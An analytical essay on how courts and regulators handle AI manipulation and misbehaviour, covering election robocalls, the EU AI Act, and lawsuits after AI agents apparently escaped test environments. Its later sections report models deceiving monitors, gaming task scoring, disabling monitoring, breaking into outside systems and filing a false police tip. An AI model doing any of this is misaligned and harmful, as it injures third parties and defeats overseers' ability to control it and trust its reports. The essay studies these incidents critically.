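The League of Women Voters and three voters won their civil suit because Kramer never appeared in court. All three voters had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) still proposed $7,500 for each of them. The magistrate judge added $500 under telephone law to $2,000 under the state election laws, and recommended tripling the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. According to the League of Women Voters, the district court then entered judgment on all four claims and permanently barred him from similar robocalls.

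The Voting Rights Act claim did concern the pressure on voters. The Act bans attempts to intimidate or coerce voters, and it could apply to a message on a website as well as a phone call. But because it covers attempts, the plaintiffs did not need to show that anyone had stayed at home. The judgment is also a weak precedent, because nobody argued Kramer's side and the magistrate judge only assumed that private citizens can sue under that part of the Act.

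If Kramer had used his own voice and number for a recorded message telling Democrats that the primary was a waste of time, he would have been expressing a political opinion, though he would still have had to follow the rules on prerecorded calls and say who was paying. A chatbot that made the same honest argument to each voter individually might well have kept more people at home, and the telephone rules would not have applied to it.

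### A European law against manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act specifically bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on both bans in February 2025.

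Suppose an AI company secretly instructs its popular chatbot to favour one candidate whenever a conversation allows, using only true statements. A regulator would have to establish three main elements.

Subliminal techniques are those people cannot consciously perceive, such as an image that flashes past too quickly, but users can read every word the chatbot writes. So the regulator would have to argue that the chatbot deceives people by posing as a neutral assistant. That argument is reasonable, though a court might hesitate to call true statements deceptive. In its guidelines, the Commission exempts lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about its aims and respectful of people's autonomy. A chatbot that a party runs under its own name would therefore normally be legal, however persuasive it was.

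*Material distortion of behaviour.* The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make one they otherwise would not have made. Voting counts as a decision, but the regulator would struggle to prove causation, as the persuaded voter would. It could partly solve this by running an experiment like Velez and colleagues', with and without the secret instruction. Article 5 covers harm to groups as well as individuals, so the regulator might not have to identify which voters changed their minds. But if an experiment found a shift of 1 point, the company would argue that this was not an appreciable impairment.

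The case would probably fail on the requirement of significant harm. The Act's preamble refers in particular to harm to physical or psychological health or to financial interests, and a voter who picks a different candidate has suffered none of these. The words "in particular" leave room for other harms, and the Commission's guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, so a regulator could argue that a distorted election significantly harms the whole electorate. No court has ruled on that argument. The case would be much easier to make if the chatbot gave people the wrong polling date, because they would lose their vote.

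The Act does not require intent to harm, so the company would not avoid liability by showing that it meant none. That makes Article 5 easier to apply than most criminal law when a model develops manipulative behavior in training.

The Act also mentions voting explicitly, but in a less strict category. It classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as "high-risk", so companies may still sell them but must manage and document the risks. Those duties do not apply until December 2027. They also depend on the purpose the provider declares for the system, and a company secretly steering votes would be unlikely to declare that purpose.

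### Who can enforce Article 5

The manipulation bans have applied since February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU* that some countries had not finished naming their authorities a week before the August deadline.

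The European Commission's AI Office gained its own enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It handles AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms and search engines, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. OpenAI's ChatGPT would therefore fall to the AI Office, while a companion app built on another company's model would usually fall to a national authority. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the rules on limitation periods for fines were still a draft in October.

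By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under the manipulation bans. The first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerned incidents at AI labs. Four months is too short to judge the AI Office, but national authorities have had 16 months.

On 2 December the EU added sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material to the list of banned practices. The deepfake ban, reprinted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. It applies even if the image did not distort anyone's behaviour or cause significant harm. European legislators could define this wrong in a sentence because they already agreed on what it was, but they have no comparable test for when persuasion becomes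 manipulation.

### Consumer and platform rules in Europe

Older European laws may suit some of these cases better than Article 5 does.

| Rule | What a regulator must show | Chatbot that secretly steers votes | Companion app that uses guilt to keep users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation, a distorted decision and significant harm | Doubtful | Doubtful for adults; stronger for children |
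| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | An unfair practice likely to distort a consumer's economic decision | Does not apply to votes | Probably applies |
| Digital Services Act, design rules | An online platform's interface that deceives or manipulates users | Only if the chatbot is part of a platform | Only if the app is a platform and consumer law does not already cover the practice |
| Digital Services Act, risk rules | A very large service's failure to assess or reduce serious risks to society | Applies if the chatbot is part of such a service | Same condition; the risks include harm to mental well-being |

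The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from 2005, and the drafters of Article 5 of the AI Act borrowed its language about distorted decisions. Unlike Article 5, the directive does not require significant harm. The Commission also interprets an economic decision broadly enough to include continuing to use a service, so a regulator could use the directive against a companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving. The directive does not cover votes, because voting is not an economic decision.

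The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce their risks to elections and public debate. A regulator does not have to prove that any voter changed sides. The European Commission used these rules in December 2024 to open a case against TikTok over Romania's presidential election, which Romania's constitutional court had annulled. The rules would apply to Grok on X, but not to a separate chatbot app unless the Commission had designated it as a very large service.

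EU rules on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, might also apply to the secretly partisan chatbot. They require labels on political messages, including some that are designed to influence an election but that no party paid for. As with Kramer's phone number, the regulator would be punishing concealment, in this case the missing label, and the company could comply by disclosing what the chatbot was doing.

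### A gap in the law, or restraint?

There is a good case that the lack of enforcement reflects a gap. A handful of companies control the chatbots that most people use, and a small effect becomes large across enough users. If 5 million voters in one state used the same chatbot and secret hints moved 1% of them on a ballot measure, that would switch 50,000 votes and change the margin by 100,000. If instead 2% of those voters argued openly with the chatbot and 21% of that group switched, only 21,000 votes would change. The hints would change more votes in total despite moving a much smaller share of the people they reach, and they are harder to notice. The 1% figure is uncertain, though, and comes from people whom researchers paid to use a chatbot heavily.

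The public has learned of such steering mainly when it was clumsy. In May 2025, Grok began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Those users had no obvious legal claim to bring.

The case for restraint rests on free speech as well as on the size of the effect. The AI in these experiments persuades people mostly with evidence, and democracies generally want voters to respond to evidence. The same ability can do good, as in nine trials where conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A government that could punish a chatbot for being too persuasive would have to decide what people should have believed without it, even though the government has an obvious stake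 in what they believe.

Commercial pressure may also limit secret steering. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants whom a chatbot secretly tried to persuade rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages during the experiment. Losing a few recommendations might not deter an owner who badly wanted a particular election result.

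For political persuasion, restraint currently looks easier to defend because the only long test in ordinary use found a very small effect. But that finding appeared in November 2026, so it cannot explain why there have been so few cases. The legal obstacles are decades older and would have blocked most cases even if the effect had been ten times as large. Companion apps are a better example of a gap, since their tactics are easy to identify and regulators could restrict them without judging anyone's politics. So far, though, researchers have shown that these tactics prolong a chat but not that they cause lasting injury.

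## AI systems that deceive or act without permission

People intended the persuasion described so far. Researchers wrote the secret instructions about basic income, and companies apparently designed the tactics that companion apps use to delay users who say goodbye. But an AI system can also mislead people or break into a computer when nobody wanted it to, which leaves prosecutors with no obvious human wrongdoer to charge.

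### Three things called deception

People use the phrase "AI deception" for three different problems.

| What happens | Example | Main legal hook | Human intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company misdescribes its AI | Workado advertises 98% accuracy | Unfair or deceptive practices; fraud if the company knew | Possible, but consumer law rarely requires it |
| A person lies with the help of AI | A scammer clones a voice to obtain a bank transfer | Fraud | Yes |
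| An AI system misleads users, testers or developers on its own | A coding assistant reports tests it never ran | None made for the purpose | No |

To win a civil fraud suit, a plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or didn't care, and meant the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also have relied on it and lost something. A customer of the coding assistant might be able to show reliance and a loss, but nobody at the company knew that this particular report was false.

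Customers can also claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness rather than intent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable on this ground because its website chatbot had misinformed Jake Moffatt about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The Munich court that ruled on Google's AI summaries likewise dismissed the defence that users can check the answers for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

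When a model misleads its developer, the developer is both the victim and the most likely defendant. If a model behaves well in safety tests and badly afterwards, the company may publish the good results because it believes them. That honest belief defeats a fraud claim, but an enforcer could still call the published results a deceptive practice, which requires no intent. So this kind of model deception will probably reach a court only after a company has published the misleading results.

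### How often models mislead people

Measured rates of deception depend heavily on the test. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported deceptive answers in 4.8% of o3's conversations and 2.1% of GPT-5's, using conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. At GPT-5's rate, a million such conversations would include 21,000 with deceptive answers.

Tests that tempt a model to misbehave produce higher figures. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that o3 took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, in 13% of cases. Training against this cut the rate to 0.4%. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught o3 trying to game the scoring of tasks instead of doing them. It detected this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and 30% on another.

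Some 2026 results are better. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test 96% of the time. Schoen and colleagues had already found that models misbehave less when they recognise a test, so part of the drop may be due to the model recognising tests.

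Courts do not punish a company for the rate at which its AI system deceives or acts without permission. But a company that has published that rate will find it hard to argue later that it could not have foreseen the behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked it for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The agents were supposed to stay inside a research environment. OpenAI says it learned that they had left when Hugging Face told it days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports about 700 attacking agents and roughly 17,600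 separate actions.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they carried out the attack, which no one had asked for. Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, meaning that they were trying to cheat.

Hugging Face, the direct victim, has not sued. Its head, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime but said the company lacked the resources for a lawsuit, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, also reports law professor Gabriel Weil's view that Hugging Face would have plausible grounds for a negligence claim. The company could argue that OpenAI should have used a stronger test environment and monitored it more closely.

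It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had interfered with a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and had also gained access to an Australian government health database. OpenAI disclosed the first two incidents only after outside researchers found them. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret because it could include many trivial events, and Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says that after he served subpoenas, the company sent mostly public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported.

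Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. *Media Monitor* reports that OpenAI restricted the access of the outside researchers who wrote the independent reports and kept the final say over what they published.

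Bonta was still promoting the case in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December, so the complaint's claims remain allegations.

### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law is mainly a consumer protection statute. It bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of these.

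An *unlawful* practice is one that breaks some other law. Bonta could in principle borrow California's hacking statute, but he would have to prove that someone knowingly broke in. An *unfair* practice is harder to define because California courts use several tests. A common one weighs the practice's harm against its usefulness.

A practice is *fraudulent* if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Despite the name, the claim does not require proof of intent or injury, and neither does deception under the FTC Act. This looks like the easiest route for California. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control with constant oversight. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that the company never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

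Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also cites the company's October report that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He treats the agents' concealment as evidence that OpenAI's reassurances were untrue, not as a wrong in itself.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October had made a similar argument, although most of their complaints concern ChatGPT's users. They accused the company of misleading people about its safety testing and of creating rogue models that lied to humans, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

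California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total could be almost anything:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading safety claim (invented figure) | 10 million | $50 billion |

A judge could impose much less. But the largest total comes from the advertising, and that total would be the same even if the agents had broken into a hospital.

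### Public nuisance

The other claim rests on public nuisance, a much older idea. A public nuisance is a condition that harms health, or interferes with people's property or comfort, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The textbook cases involve smoke, sewage and blocked roads. The state has to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant created it or helped create it.

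Nuisance law fits near misses better than negligence law does, because a court can order a defendant to *abate* a nuisance, or remove the danger before it hurts anyone else. California's lawyers argue that any service relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that they also raise the possibility of agents interfering with power grids, hospitals and banks.

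OpenAI will probably dispute the first element. The main attack had one known victim, a company, and worry about power grids is not yet interference with them. In *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), a California appeal court refused to let property owners bring a private nuisance claim based only on fear of an accident at nearby jet fuel tanks. Bonta has a stronger case because he represents the public and several break-ins did happen, but a judge could still find the danger to the wider community too speculative.

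Whether the conduct was unreasonable depends partly on its social value. OpenAI can argue that companies have to test dangerous abilities to learn about them before release, and that this sometimes means switching safeguards off. Bonta answers that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. He seems right on containment, since the value of a test doesn't excuse containing it poorly.

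Courts have disagreed about new kinds of nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint makers responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, when they knew it was hazardous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioids because it did not want nuisance law to cover the sale of lawful products. That objection has less force here because OpenAI was running the agents itself, which is closer to a factory leaking chemicals than to a company selling paint.

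### Why hacking law fits badly

Prosecutors would have a straightforward case if employees had done what the agents did. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident "would read like a criminal indictment" if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the attack while it was going on. The part of the statute that covers reckless damage still requires the access itself to be intentional.

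Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not pursue a charge under the current statute, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees. He thinks the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, but that after the second, third or fourth, nobody can claim not to know what the agents might do.

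Kajunju's argument is reasonable as a matter of blame, but it probably doesn't satisfy the statute. Knowing that an agent may someday break into a computer is closer to recklessness or negligence than to knowledge of a particular break-in. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the situation to keeping a tiger without a lock on its cage. The comparison supports a civil suit better than a prosecution. Under traditional tort law, the owner of an escaped tiger must pay for the injuries even if the cage was locked, but the escape doesn't make the owner guilty of assault.

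Awkwardly, a company has a better defence the less it can predict what its models will do. Just Security, a law and policy site, has made this point about generative AI and criminal law in general. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that by mid-October no one had brought criminal charges over the break-ins, and two senators had introduced a bill to extend the hacking statute to the operators of AI agents.

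### The false police tip

In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) responded by asking whether Anthropic too might be liable under the hacking statute. On 9 October, the company reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases its model, Claude, had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

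In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In Pennsylvania, it is a crime to report an offence to the police knowing that it did not occur, or to give them false information in order to implicate someone. A person who had invented the same tip might well have been charged. Here no person knew about the tip when the model sent it, so no one can be charged with the offence. That is tolerable when nobody acted on the message, but the same lack of knowledge would protect the company if police had arrested an innocent man.

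No charge or fine appears to have followed. The FTC was investigating Anthropic, but that inquiry began before the October report. The clearest consequence is a private suit that four advocacy groups filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, under the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta is using. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the police tip and Claude's access to vote count data in Georgia among the incidents. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want a court to halt further development.

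The groups must first show that they are entitled to sue. Under this law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fighting the practice as such a loss, so the groups may meet this requirement. They will find it much harder to persuade a judge to stop an entire industry.

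The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They cite Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. If that is true, it strengthens Shavell's case for setting safety rules in advance.

California has sued OpenAI but not Anthropic, Google or Meta, which have all acknowledged similar incidents, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some basis. But the Hugging Face attack lasted longer and involved far more agents than the police tip did, and Bonta says OpenAI obstructed his investigation. Either would be a sensible reason to begin with OpenAI, and the first concerns severity.

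### Laws written for frontier AI

California already had a statute for the most advanced AI developers when the attack happened. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

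The definition of an incident excludes most of what happened. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other provisions depend on a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack apparently met neither threshold. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told MIT Technology Review that only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify. New York and Illinois have similar thresholds.

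One provision does require developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that disabled monitoring inside the company seem to come close to meeting these conditions. A developer that did not want to report would say that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased, and the state would have little information to dispute this.

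SB 53 is narrow partly because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required broader incident reports, annual audits and a means of shutting models down. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, now calls the narrower version a mistake.

California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. The first page of Bonta's complaint names only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, although he accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework, for which SB 53 allows penalties 400 times as large per violation. He may use a violation of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice in the unfair competition claim. Or he may have wanted to avoid arguing about whether the attack involved the catastrophic risks that the statute's frameworks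 cover.

The European Union's reporting duties look broader. Since August 2025, companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include death, major harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

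Two things complicate using the AI Act against OpenAI. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack involved both released models and a more powerful experimental one. The attack also happened before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The Office can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not appear to have issued a fine over a missing incident report.

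### Export controls

The US government acted much faster against Anthropic, using a law about foreign trade. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal affairs site Lawfare, concluded that the government now has something close to a licensing system, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

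Export controls let officials stop a technology from reaching foreigners who might use it against the United States. Officials don't have to wait for an injury or prove negligence, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the court review that government agencies ordinarily face. They can therefore act in days, which is an advantage when the risk is severe. The same features would let an official punish a company for political reasons, and developers cannot prepare to meet a standard because none has been published.

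The power also depends on who receives a model. An experimental model that never leaves the company's premises is not obviously an export, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

### What a company would have to change

One way to judge whether a law reaches severe risk is to ask what a company must do to comply with it.

| Power | What sets it off | What would satisfy it |
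|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition law, deception claim | A misleading statement | Accurate statements, or fewer of them |
| Public nuisance | A substantial, unreasonable danger to the community | Removing the danger |
| Export controls | A national security concern about foreign access | Limiting who can use the model |
| SB 53 reporting | Death, injury, or a sharply higher catastrophic risk | A report to the state |
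| EU incident reporting | Serious harm | A report and corrective measures |

Only the nuisance claim would directly force OpenAI to contain its agents before they hurt someone, and no court has yet applied nuisance law to an AI agent. The deception claim is easier to win, but OpenAI could comply by describing its testing honestly, without containing its agents. The law therefore currently addresses this risk mostly indirectly, through claims about other conduct. *Media Monitor* points out that legislators wrote consumer statutes to catch companies that scam their customers, not companies that lose control of their software.

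The substitutes may persist. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing US law covers rogue agents.

Still, California's suit complicates the view that severity hardly matters. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack and the victim chose not to sue, yet the state went to court, largely because of what similar agents might do next. A judge may well dismiss the nuisance claim and let the deception claim proceed, in which case the law would punish the deception even though the danger prompted the suit. If the nuisance claim survives, a legal category that courts developed for smoke and sewage will cover a loss-of-control incident fairly directly.

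## How legal exposure changes what AI companies fix

If the law covers only some of the harms a company causes, the company has the most reason to work on those. In economists' general model of this response, people focus on the parts of a job that someone rewards or punishes.

### Effort follows measurement

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for high scores makes teachers work harder on basic skills, and if the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours, pupils get less of the other kind. For a teacher who doesn't mind financial risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured teaching is

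$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured teaching. *C*₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one makes the other for the teacher, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured teaching gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than *B*₁, perhaps zero. If they help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, since a builder rushing to meet a deadline would take less care in ways the owner cannot measure.

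Liability affects an AI company much as the bonus affects the teacher. Taken literally, the formula implies that courts should go easier on harms the law already covers so that companies have more time for the rest, which nobody would accept for child abuse images. The paper also finds that an employer does best to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which suggests a more acceptable remedy. A company could give child safety and chatbot personality to separate teams with their own budgets, so that a lawsuit about one would not take staff from the other.

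### A worked example

Imagine a company with 4 units of safety effort to divide between two harms of size 10 and 100. It spends *x* on the first and *y* on the second, and each harm shrinks exponentially with effort, so the total left is

$$H = 10e^{-x} + 100e^{-y}, \qquad x + y = 4$$

Lawsuits and fines make the company bear 50% of the first harm but only 1% of the second. Its own bill is therefore 5*e*⁻ˣ + *e*⁻ʸ. It keeps moving effort until the last bit saves it the same amount on either harm, which happens when

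$$x - y = \ln(5/1) \approx 1.6$$

So the company spends 2.8 units on the small harm and 1.2 on the large one, and total harm is about 31. To minimise total harm, it would have to spend 0.85 units on the small harm and 3.15 on the large one. That would reduce total harm to about 8.6, but raise the company's own bill from 0.6 to 2.2.

Law is only one reason a company bears part of a harm. Bad publicity can raise its share, and so can employees who refuse to work on a product they think is hurting people. Customers can raise or lower it. The table keeps the company's share of the small harm at 50% and varies its share of the large one.

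| Share of the large harm borne | Possible reason | *x* | *y* | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Users like the harmful feature, and lost sales cancel any legal saving | 4.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1% | Weak legal exposure only | 2.8 | 1.2 | 31 |
| 5% | Some bad publicity | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 10% | Publicity and pressure from staff | 1.65 | 2.35 | 11.5 |
| 50% | Same exposure as for the small harm | 0.85 | 3.15 | 8.6 |

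Raising the share from 1% to 5% halves the total harm, and raising it further to 50% adds a much smaller reduction. So a modest penalty for a neglected harm might achieve most of the possible reduction. The top row is the worrying one for sycophancy, because people in experiments prefer flattering models.

The example depends heavily on the fixed budget. If the company could instead hire as much help as it wanted at 0.3 per unit of effort, it would choose almost the same 2.8 and 1.2 units, but the two decisions would no longer affect each other, so dropping the penalty for the small harm would not increase effort on the large one. The law would still give the company too little reason to address the large harm, but it would not draw effort away from it. Experienced safety staff are hard to find in a few weeks but not in a few years, so diversion is more plausible just after a lawsuit than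 in the long run.

Work on one harm can also reduce another. If each unit spent on the small harm had the same effect on the large harm as a quarter of a unit spent on it directly, the company would concentrate even more on the small harm, but total harm would fall from 31 to about 23.

### Visible procedures

The sociologist Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, gives reasons to doubt Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that effort on a measured task does some good. Nearly every large American employer adopted an antidiscrimination policy after the Civil Rights Act, but women and minorities remained underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work, explains that the Act never clearly defined discrimination. That left managers to decide what compliance meant, and they often chose policies and training that changed little.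 Judges then began to treat these policies as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they worked. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, interviewed engineers and privacy professionals and found much the same in technology companies, where audits and paper trails had replaced actual privacy.

Chatbot law invites this too, because a judge can easily check whether a company has published a suicide protocol, as California requires, but not whether the protocol helps anyone. Still, *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, points out that managers' versions of the law do not always make things worse. OpenAI released its flattering update partly because it had no procedure to test for sycophancy.

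### Product changes after legal action

If legal exposure matters, companies should change their products after lawsuits and investigations. Several did, and quickly.

| Company | Legal event | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | First death lawsuit, October 2024 | Limits on sexual chat with minors, the same day |
| Character.AI | FTC inquiry, September 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, announced 29 October 2025 |
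| OpenAI | First death lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Florida's suit, June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 |
| xAI | Ofcom's first contact, 5 January 2026 | Limits on Grok's images, 9 and 14 January 2026 |
| Luka (Replika) | Italian order, February 2023 | Erotic role play removed, the same month |

Timing alone is weak evidence, because these companies change their products constantly and some change would follow almost any event. There is also no good comparison group, because the seven companies in the FTC inquiry included most of the obvious ones to compare with Character.AI. Company announcements may not mean much either, since Popchanovska and colleagues caution that a reported response doesn't establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked.

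eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* dates Character.AI's first change to the day of Megan Garcia's lawsuit. The company can't have built the change that day, so it may have known that a suit was coming or been planning the limits anyway.

The second change is the best evidence that legal pressure works, because the company itself cited regulators as a reason. It said it had received questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Two senators had proposed barring minors from AI companions the day before. The change also cost fairly little. Under-18s were about a tenth of 20 million users, and PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put annualised revenue at about $30 million in mid-2025, mostly from subscriptions. If minors paid as often as adults, the company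 was risking perhaps $3 million a year, and a jury could easily award more than that in one death case. The company was already looking for a buyer or new investors, who may have wanted the risk gone, but that would still partly reflect legal pressure, since the lawsuits were a large part of the risk.

Adults gained almost nothing from Character.AI's teen ban. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, said the company had left in place the design features that make people emotionally dependent, "not just for children, but also for people over 18" (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The ban was partial even for children. The Kentucky Attorney General complained that it covered only open-ended chat and still let minors use a feature called Stories, where they could set up explicit and romantic scenarios between bots.

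A voluntary change can also disappear when a company is sold. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse Character.ai's limits on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General. They had set nine conditions for any buyer, but the standard sale contract the company filed in November contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The judge could still add conditions when approving the sale.

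Legal pressure may contribute to a company's failure as well as redirect its effort. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's bankruptcy announcement, mentions "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns that the app would close if nobody bid to keep it running. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that blames high costs and possible liability from lawsuits. Both statements come from a company with reasons to present its failure sympathetically, but they make it harder to dismiss the possibility that legal pressure contributed.

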